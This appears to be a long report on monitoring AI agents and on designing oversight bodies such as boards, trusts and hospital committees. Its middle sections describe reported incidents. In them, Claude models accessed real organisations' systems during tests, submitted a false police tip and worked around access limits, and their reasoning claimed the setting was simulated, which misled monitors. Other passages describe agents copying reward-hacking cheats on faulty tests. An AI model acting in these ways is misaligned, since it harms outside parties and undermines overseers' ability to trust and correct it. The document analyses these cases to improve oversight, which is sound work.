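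As an agent becomes more reliable, each alarm is less likely to be real. If engineers reduce the failures from 10 a day to 1, the same monitor still raises 200 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 223 is real. The company should reset the threshold after such an improvement, or reviewers will learn to dismiss alarms by habit. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

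The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 2% for rules that aren't written for a particular job. Zheng and colleagues cite a replay of recorded runs in which generic monitoring rules caught about 70% of successful attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs on AgentDojo. At that rate, the company would get more than 2,900 false alarms a day, which would take over 240 hours to review.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of alarms people have to review. If it keeps 8 of the 9 real alarms and discards 90% of the false ones, people have 28 left to review, which takes under two and a half hours. This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first, because two monitors that both read the agent's reasoning are likely to make the same mistakes.

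### Guards that block harmless actions

Some checks run just before a change takes effect and block it automatically, so a false alarm there stops a task from being completed as well as wasting a reviewer's time. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measures these losses for one common problem, in which the facts change between when an agent reads them and when it acts.

In one of the study's examples, an agent reads that a snapshot of some data has passed validation and decides to promote it, that is, to put it into use. Before it does, another program changes the snapshot's record. If the change is a routine audit entry, the promotion is still safe. If the snapshot has now failed validation, it isn't. Zheng and colleagues built matching pairs of harmless and harmful changes for sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a user's access. They ran them on a real database with three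 kinds of guard:

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record has a new version number | 80% | 38.1% |
| the conditions that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards let through an unsafe change under the conditions the study specified. Without a guard, 45.5% of runs ended in one. The stricter guards were therefore no safer in this test, and they blocked much useful work. Even the best guard's completion rate was well below 100% because the figures include runs in which the right response was to refuse.

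However, the guard that checks safety conditions missed all five hazards that the researchers added outside its written conditions. It looked only at the record the agent was changing, but an action's safety can also depend on other records or outside services. The shop can probably write down the conditions that matter for a familiar operation such as a refund, but if nobody understands an operation well, blocking on any change may be worth the delays.

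The results also depended on the source of the version number that a guard used. Unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the guard used the number that the model had written in its request, and in none when it used the number that the software had recorded as the agent read the data. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its requests. Larger models may copy numbers more reliably, but recording the number in software removes the problem with little overhead.

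These were scripted tests, and the researchers timed each change to fall between reading and writing. The percentages compare the guards but don't measure how often a live system would block harmless work.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records, reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

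The tests were security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. An outside partner's test environment had an open internet connection that neither company knew about, and the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. Both companies wrongly assumed this limit existed, and it is easy to leave out an alarm for breaking a limit when nobody thinks the agent can break it.

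In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic came across them in August while assembling records for METR, which is investigating the incidents. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

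The wider search shows the false-alarm problem in practice. Its first step flagged about 1.9% of the transcripts, close to the 2% in the worked example, but the four incidents consisted of only seven runs. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 767,000 hours to review the flagged transcripts. The wider search was also better suited to detecting a missing limit. The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed access was possible, but Anthropic didn't know about all of them. The wider search looked for traces of access, so it didn't depend on knowing which environments had a connection.

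In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and one sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's filters marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a news item that draws on TechCrunch and the BBC.

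| Event | Discovery | Delay | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, the fourth incident | August | About seven months | By 9 September |
| April 2026, the earliest of the first three | 23–24 July | About three months | From 27 July |
| 18 July 2026, the false tip | 28 September | 72 days | 7 or 8 October |

Bot Mutiny takes the discovery date for the false tip from TechCrunch. News accounts date the notification to 7 October, while Anthropic dates it to 8 October and says it told the department once its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their real-world impact minimal. A spam filter caught the false tip, but a similar delay after a data leak could do a great deal of harm.

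The false tip also involved a missing limit, but of a different kind. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but not the submission of forms in general. A monitor that checked only those rules might have found no violation.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

In the July cases, the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic had the evidence in its own records, but the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out.

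Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. A company that reviews a random 10% of its runs has a 90% chance of missing an incident that occurred in a single run, as three of these four did, and about a 66% chance of missing one spread over four runs.

A real-time monitor would have had many chances to intervene. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In the January incident, the model had made its own exercise impossible to complete and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it from stopping. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the run ended only when it had used up its computing budget. That budget was meant to control costs, and a monitor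 should have stopped the run much earlier.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products like Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run missed the most serious incident, because the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the tests are weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform on something new.

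Anthropic itself made a similar mistake in its July report, which relied on the models' reasoning to conclude that they had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the most serious incident with altered evidence. The model usually continued even when there were clearer signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said.

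A monitor needs a list of the systems a task covers as well as information about the agent's internet connection, because the connection may be intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave a model internet access in its own security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

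### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The main new monitor is a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

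Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new practices when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers confirm that the exercise is solvable, because agents are more likely to go out of scope when the intended route is closed.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
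- A monitor that has this scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works, and a violation ends the run.

One change affects only the wording of prompts, which should now include instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have internet access". The claim becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, and it may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated ones. The instruction still applies in that case, and a monitor can check whether the model follows it.

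After the October cases, Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to Bot Mutiny, the restriction will last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, new tools blocked every case in the October report, but the company evidently doesn't consider that sufficient. The false tip predates the August changes, so it isn't evidence that they failed.

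### Cheating that spreads between agents

The false-alarm calculation treats each of the 10,000 runs as separate, with 10 failures among them. But agents that share their work can also pick up failures from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code specifically to pass a test. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

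When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In live teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so starting a new session removes most of the increase.

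In one experiment, detecting cheats was not enough to stop cheating from spreading among agents. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, which is excellent by the usual measure. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there cheated themselves.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat and 64 to submit honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters among the remaining 191 rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from the honest agents kept the share of cheaters among the 191 at 12% after three rounds.

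When a company runs many cooperating agents, a slow response can therefore allow more violations, as well as letting the first one last longer. The average catch rate is also less reassuring, because a monitor that catches 9 out of 10 unrelated failures may miss every one in a group that uses the same trick. When an alarm turns out to be real, reviewers should check every agent that read the offending work, and engineers should remove that work from the shared record or at least isolate it. Vaid didn't test whether removal stops the spread, but cheats did keep spreading when rejected ones were left in view.

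Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one comparison, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, against 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't see and so can't write code to match.

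The networks and most of the other experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. A company can't assume that its own agents will spread violations at these rates, but it can't find out by testing them one at a time.

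## Kinds of oversight body and the powers they hold

A monitor can report that agents are copying one another's cheats, but somebody has to decide whether to keep those agents running, and whether to change any agent's limits. Suppose the shop's product team wants to raise the refund agent's limit from 200 to 1,000 euros per refund because employees are falling behind with the larger claims. The team has an interest in the decision, so the shop may want other people to review the request.

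That is a job for an oversight body. There are four main kinds, and each would handle the team's request differently.

- **A board committee** consists of some of the company's directors. It can refuse the higher limit, and managers must comply if the full board has delegated that decision to it.
- **An internal executive review group** consists of the company's own managers and specialists. It can hold up the change, but the chief executive can overrule the group or dissolve it.
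- **An advisory ethics board** consists of outsiders whom the company asks for opinions. It can recommend keeping the 200-euro limit, and the shop can ignore the recommendation.
- **A separately constituted body** exists legally apart from the company, for example as a trust. A contract or a special class of shares lets it decide certain questions. If its contract covers refund limits, the shop would breach the contract by raising the limit without its consent.

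| | Board committee | Internal review group | Advisory ethics board | Separately constituted body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Company law and the company's charter | An internal policy | An invitation or a service contract | A trust, a contract or share rights |
| Who appoints and removes members | The full board | Management | Usually the company | Often the body itself, after the first appointments |
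| Information | Directors' right to company records | Daily contact with the teams | Whatever the company shares | Whatever its founding documents guarantee |
| Budget | The company's | Staff time | Fees and expenses from the company | Ideally money paid in years ahead |
| Do its decisions bind? | Yes, within its delegated powers | Only while senior management backs it | No | Yes, within its remit |

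Access to information can matter as much as the power to decide. The product team could truthfully tell any of these bodies that the agent still can't pay out more than 5,000 euros in a day. But at one refund a minute, a faulty agent would now reach that limit in 5 minutes instead of 25. If the shop takes 15 minutes to stop the agent, the most the shop could lose rises from 3,000 euros to 5,000. A body that reads only the team's summary would probably approve the change without knowing this.

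### Mandates, structures and votes

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses the choices a company faces when setting up an ethics board, a term it uses for both internal and external committees. A board's responsibilities could include advising the directors, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. Giving a board more responsibilities doesn't necessarily make a company safer. Schuett and colleagues warn that if other teams start to rely on the board's risk assessments, they may do their own less thoroughly, which is dangerous when a part-time board can do little more than a sanity check.

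Choosing between an internal and an external oversight body mostly means trading off information against independence. Employees know how the company works and whom to ask, but management can disband their group, and they have little protection if they push for unwelcome measures. Outsiders can speak more freely but learn less about the company.

DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its protein-structure prediction system. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership and regularly invites engineers to its working groups. These are plausible examples of what oversight bodies can achieve when they are close to the work. The evidence on AlphaFold comes from DeepMind itself, though, and the company was already inclined to handle that release carefully, so it was an easier test of an internal group than trying to stop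 a profitable product would be.

An oversight body's voting rules can decide the outcome. If seven of its ten members attend a meeting, a majority of those present is four votes, but a majority of all members is six. Schuett and colleagues point out that a high threshold can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction is safe depends on the default. A failure to agree stops a launch if the launch needs the body's approval, but lets it go ahead if the body has to vote to stop it.

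An oversight body also has to be able to meet in time to act. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, requires at least two days' notice for remote meetings, except in an imminent emergency. The runs in Anthropic's evaluation incidents lasted at most about 34 hours, so a body that required two days' notice and had no emergency exception could not have met before the runs ended. Oversight bodies are better suited to deciding in advance who may stop an agent than to stopping it themselves.

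An outside body whose decisions bind a company by contract still can't physically prevent a launch, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach. A company that expects to earn more from the launch than it would owe may decide to breach the contract and pay. Some contracts may also let the company's directors override the body, for instance by the same majority the body reached.

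### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and shut it down about a week later. Its eight members were to meet four times a year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. The Responsible AI Institute attributes the closure to criticism of the council's membership and its lack of transparency.

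The council didn't last long enough to show whether Google would have taken its advice, although the case is often cited against advisory boards. It does show that the council had little protection, since Google had created it by an announcement and could end it by another.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, gave its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board a much better start. The board operated for three years and published two annual reports, with research and staff support from the Policing Project, an outside organisation. Its 11 members each received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 in a year with the usual two meetings.

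In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. The board had no guarantee that the company would consult it before announcing a product of this kind, and more money or better-qualified members would not have made up for that. Axon could have given this guarantee and still kept all of its power to decide.

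Public resignation is the strongest protest available to an advisory board, but members can use it only once. Later that year Axon announced a new council of outside advisers, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, but most of the members who had been willing to protest had left.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known company-created body with binding powers. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the Board's members. Schuett and colleagues put the Board's annual budget at $20 million, which Meta pays several years in advance so that it can't cut off funds after an unwelcome ruling. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. In the Board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, members recall that Meta could not fire them over decisions it disliked.

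Meta's Oversight Board has binding power only over whether a particular post stays up or comes down. On everything else, such as changes to Meta's policies, the Board makes recommendations that Meta must answer publicly but may reject. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

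Both writers are members of the Board, so they have a stake in its reputation. Outside scholars are also fairly positive about its results. Despite its sceptical title, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) credits the Board with meaningful independence from Meta and with real reforms to content moderation. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) finds that the Board has increased transparency and influenced Meta's policies. Chu compares it with the certified bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those bodies operate under a statute but can't impose a binding settlement, while the Board can bind Meta through a private arrangement.

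Several members now want AI companies to learn from this model. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a Board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens' song. This worked because the crew controlled the ropes and ignored his orders to untie him. A company that can dissolve its oversight body, or stop paying for it, can still escape oversight.

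Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies set up independent bodies with irrevocable funding. Members would serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause, and the bodies would publish their decisions with reasons. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance but think the same principles for constraining private power apply to both.

That is reasonable for funding and terms of office, but the Board's binding power is harder to transfer. The Board usually rules on a post after Meta has acted, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. For irreversible actions, such as an agent deleting a database, the body would have to decide beforehand, on technical evidence and probably against a deadline. The refund agent is closer to Meta's situation, because the shop could still pay any customer whom the agent had wrongly turned down. An independent body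 could review disputed refusals one by one.

### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the formal power to remove the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

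OpenAI's directors therefore had the power to remove the chief executive and used it, but they couldn't make the decision last. Removing a chief executive works only if enough employees stay to work for the successor and enough investors and suppliers keep dealing with the company. The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days and gave the staff few details about their reasons. Their decision was like a run-time assurance system disconnecting the primary controller without a backup that could fly the aircraft.

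They also used the most drastic power a board has. Delaying one product for a month disrupts everyone else much less, because employees keep their jobs and their chief executive, and investors can wait. A body that can take small steps is more likely to act early, and if it later needs to take a larger step, it can point to the reasons it recorded for the earlier ones.

The employees can equally be seen as a check on a poorly explained decision, so this doesn't prove that the directors were right. Few people would want four directors to be able to do whatever they like with a company unopposed. But Schuett and colleagues list employees' threats to leave among the ways to make a company follow its ethics board, and at OpenAI employees used the same threat to reverse the overseers' decision. An organisation that relies on an oversight body's power should ask who would have to cooperate when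 the body uses it, and what those people would lose.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's present committee has narrower powers that are easier to use. Altman was originally a member but left in September 2024, when the committee went from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations, and gained the power to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). A year later, Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel that could halt a release it found unsafe. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, said its concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

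The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to the Foundation, the committee governs safety and security practices at both organisations. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee.

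A committee's independence depends on the independence of its directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement with California, finds that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the for-profit's board. Those two are Kolter and Christiano, who attends the for-profit's board as a non-voting observer. The committee is more independent than this count suggests, because its chair and newest member have no duties as directors of the for-profit. But the arrangement is less reassuring if the committee needs the backing of the full Foundation board, where nine of the 11 directors have duties to both organisations.

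The agreement behind the committee could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the Foundation keeps a veto on safety and security, but that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing. Fortune draws a comparison with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board was supposed to protect its social mission after a larger company bought it.

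Another problem, raised in a Just Security article, is that the committee's decisions are not public. OpenAI added mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, including some from former employees. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee found those features acceptable, objected and was overruled, or never considered them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano writes that joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He also writes that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a view that is in tension with the committee's secrecy.

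The committee also depends on employees being willing to tell it things. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI fired from its safety and alignment staff, appealed to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, the committee now gets less information, even though its formal powers haven't changed.

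### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose directors but no say over individual releases. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned stock market listing, describes a special class of shares that generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. These shares carry no right to profits and no vote on other matters.

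The trust acquired this power in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which the trust was to elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-appointed directors a majority. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions by the company. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, which says they choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic says they also advise its board and leadership on critical decisions, but this advice is not binding.

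If the trustees think a planned release is too dangerous, they can warn the directors, who can order a delay. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace those they elected. The new majority can then order the delay or, as a last resort, replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. This process may take longer than the release, so the trust is better placed to shape how the company behaves over years than to stop a release next week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

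The founders will hold considerable power after the listing. A company they control will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. On a board of five, the trust would elect three directors and the founders could decide the other two. Mowshowitz reads the rules as also letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would resemble what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, except that here the rules would provide for it.

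Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but criticise its secrecy. When they wrote in July 2026, its governing agreement was not public, trustees served terms of only one year, and shareholders had poorly understood powers to override the trust. The registration statement has since made parts of the structure public. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure for profit after the listing will test the company's commitment. The trust has not yet had a public conflict with Anthropic, so nobody knows how it would fare in one.

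### Whether a body without a veto is worth having

Most organisations that use agents will not create a trust or hand a veto to outsiders. An advisory board is much easier to set up, but it might do more harm than good. The case against it goes like this:

1. An advisory body cannot stop a decision.
2. People trust a company more if respected outsiders review its decisions.
3. The company benefits from that trust even if it ignores the advice or never asks for it.
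4. An advisory body can therefore make it easier for a company to take risks, and the public would be better off without one.

Advice can do more than Step 1 suggests, although Step 1 is true. Meta adopted about three quarters of the recommendations it was free to reject, or some 225 out of 300. That figure should be discounted somewhat because it includes partial adoption and the Board did the counting. The Board may also avoid recommendations that have no chance, and the 75 or so that Meta didn't adopt could include the most important ones. Still, so much advice very likely made some difference. Advisers can also notice a hazard that the product team has missed and is glad to fix, so no veto is needed.

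A veto can reduce the information an oversight body receives, because managers may speak less openly to people who can block their product. I think this matters little where a company is already guarded with everyone, and a board with a right to documents depends less on anyone's openness.

Step 3 is the strongest part of the argument. Axon benefited from having an ethics board for three years, then bypassed it on a product that plainly called for its advice. Critics call the use of ethics for publicity "ethics washing". But the company keeps the undeserved credit only as long as outsiders don't know what happened. When Axon's board members resigned publicly and explained why, the company lost the credibility the board had given it. Board members who have signed away the right to speak can't withdraw their support in this way, so people should think hard before joining a board that requires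 it.

So step 4 holds for an advisory body that the company can bypass in secret, but not for every advisory body. If the shop sets up an advisory board, it should commit in writing to consult the board before raising any limit on the agent, give it the engineers' calculations as well as the product team's summary, and answer its advice with reasons. The board should be free to publish its advice and the shop's answer, with customers' details removed. The shop could still raise the refund limit to 1,000 euros against the board's advice, but it couldn't let customers believe that the board had agreed.

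These terms are enough for a refund limit, because the shop can lower it again after a bad week and the daily budget caps the loss in the meantime. They are not enough when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once others have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw them, so a warning in the board's next annual report would come too late.

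## Who should sit on an oversight body

Sharing the engineers' calculations with an advisory board helps only if a member can follow them. At the shop, a member has to notice how much faster a faulty agent could use up the daily budget if the limit per refund were 1,000 euros. An engineer would probably spot this, but only someone who has run a service desk would know whether anybody could react in time on a Sunday evening.

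### Qualities that are hard to combine

An oversight body for AI agents needs at least six qualities among its members.

| Quality | What such a member might ask about the 1,000-euro limit | Why it is hard to combine with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge of agents | Can a customer split one claim across several orders? | The people who know this agent best built it |
| Knowledge of the field of use | Which claims are causing the backlog? | The managers who know the backlog want it gone |
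| Experience of safety-critical operations | When did anyone last test the freeze? | People from aviation or nuclear power may know little about retail or language models |
| Law and audit | Do the refunds in the log match the bank statements? | The company's own lawyers work to protect the company |
| Independence from the product's success | Why not keep the old limit? | Outsiders know least about how the company works |
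| Standing to speak for people affected | What happens to customers whom the agent refuses? | Most customers have neither the time nor the training |

Hardly anyone has all six, so a body has to spread them over several seats. Filling each seat can still involve trade-offs. Schuett and colleagues note that directors and managers tend to take senior people more seriously, which matters most on a board that can only advise. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. A celebrity may help the company's publicity more than its safety.

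It is also easy to assume that members know enough about AI without checking. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) argues that hospitals rarely consider AI competence when defining governance roles, and that people should complete basic training and an assessment before they may approve anything. A demanding test would exclude most patients and customers, but a modest one would still be useful, because a customer representative doesn't have to read code but should understand why a rule in the agent's instructions is not a hard limit.

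### Size, terms, pay and removal

Most AI ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members. Microsoft's AETHER Committee had 20 and Meta's Oversight Board had 22 when Schuett and colleagues compared them. A larger board can handle more cases and include people from more backgrounds, but a smaller one reaches agreement more easily. Conflicts of interest matter more on a small board. One compromised member can supply one of the four votes needed for a simple majority on a board of seven, compared with one of eleven on a board of 21.

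The choice of the first members can threaten an oversight board's survival, as it did at Google. Schuett and colleagues therefore often favour having a separate formation committee, with the time and expertise to choose them, as Meta did. Axon's directors appointed the company's oversight board themselves. Later members are more independent if the oversight board chooses them. Fixed terms also protect independence, particularly if staggered so that the company can never replace a majority at once.

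Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Members should never be removed for the substance of their decisions. A company can also remove someone more quietly by declining to renew their term, so a single longer term protects members better than several short ones that management can renew.

Schuett and colleagues consider unpaid service reasonable only for part-time or light-touch boards. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries. A large fee can make members reluctant to annoy whoever pays it, while unpaid service restricts membership to people who can afford to give up a day's work, which few warehouse workers can. Fixing the fee for the whole term, and never paying it in company shares, reduces that reluctance without excluding people who need the pay.

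Members with a conflict of interest must abstain, which can make it harder to reach a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. Suppose a seven-member body needs four votes to approve a change. If one member is ill and two have a conflict, the other four must all agree. If the body instead needs only a majority of those voting and has no quorum, two people could approve a change when only three turn up. Naming a deputy for each seat makes both situations less likely.

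### Who sits on hospital committees

Hospitals have been reviewing deployed AI systems for longer than most companies have run agents. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry members. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (Robertson and Cohen, 2026) notes that the guidance's core recommendations include multidisciplinary governance committees.

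Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* lists the expertise that a governance team "could include":

- executive leadership
- regulatory and ethical compliance
- information technology
- safety and incident reporting
- clinical or operational expertise
- cybersecurity and data privacy
- people who reflect the needs of those affected, such as staff, patients and caregivers

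The team doesn't have to be a new body. Its leader should have technology expertise, including in AI "if available", which suggests that many hospitals have trouble finding AI expertise. The hospital's governing board should receive regular updates. The list covers most of the six qualities, but it has no rules on the number of seats, voting, or members' independence from the people who want the tool.

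CHAI followed this with detailed playbooks in May 2026, which it developed with more than 150 health AI leaders, according to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification soon afterwards. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification assesses an organisation's governance and does not certify individual AI products.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports an official survey that asked US hospitals using predictive AI who was accountable for evaluating it. In 2024, 66% named a specific committee or task force, 60% department leaders and 41% IT staff. About three quarters named more than one party, and a quarter named four. The figures don't show who sits on the committees.

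*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 36 US medical research institutions, 28 of which had a formal committee or task force for generative AI. Senior leaders took part in decisions at 94.4% of the institutions. Nurses, patients and community representatives took part far less often, and institutions without a formal committee involved no patients or community representatives. Ethicists took part at 36.1% of the institutions. The respondents were themselves leaders, so they may have overestimated leaders' role.

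A radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that many NHS trusts still have no AI committee and don't know who should be on one.

Members' influence on an oversight body depends on its voting and quorum rules as well as their expertise. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* gives a vote to nine units, including ethics, nursing informatics and the IT department. Patient experience, legal counsel and compliance attend as guests without a vote. The committee endorses a tool only if all voting members present agree, so an ethics representative who attends can block any tool. But only six of the nine units must be present for a vote, so the committee could endorse a tool at a meeting that ethics, nursing and quality all missed, although the charter asks every unit to send someone each time. A quorum rule that requires the essential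 units to be present would prevent this.

The two surveys count committees, participants and evaluations, but they don't measure harm prevented. No institution in Idnay and colleagues' survey reported that generative AI had improved patient outcomes, but three quarters were still experimenting with it, so this is weak evidence about their committees. To learn whether giving a patient a seat prevents harm, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals with and without a patient member and count the errors that reached patients. Neither survey made this comparison.

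### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

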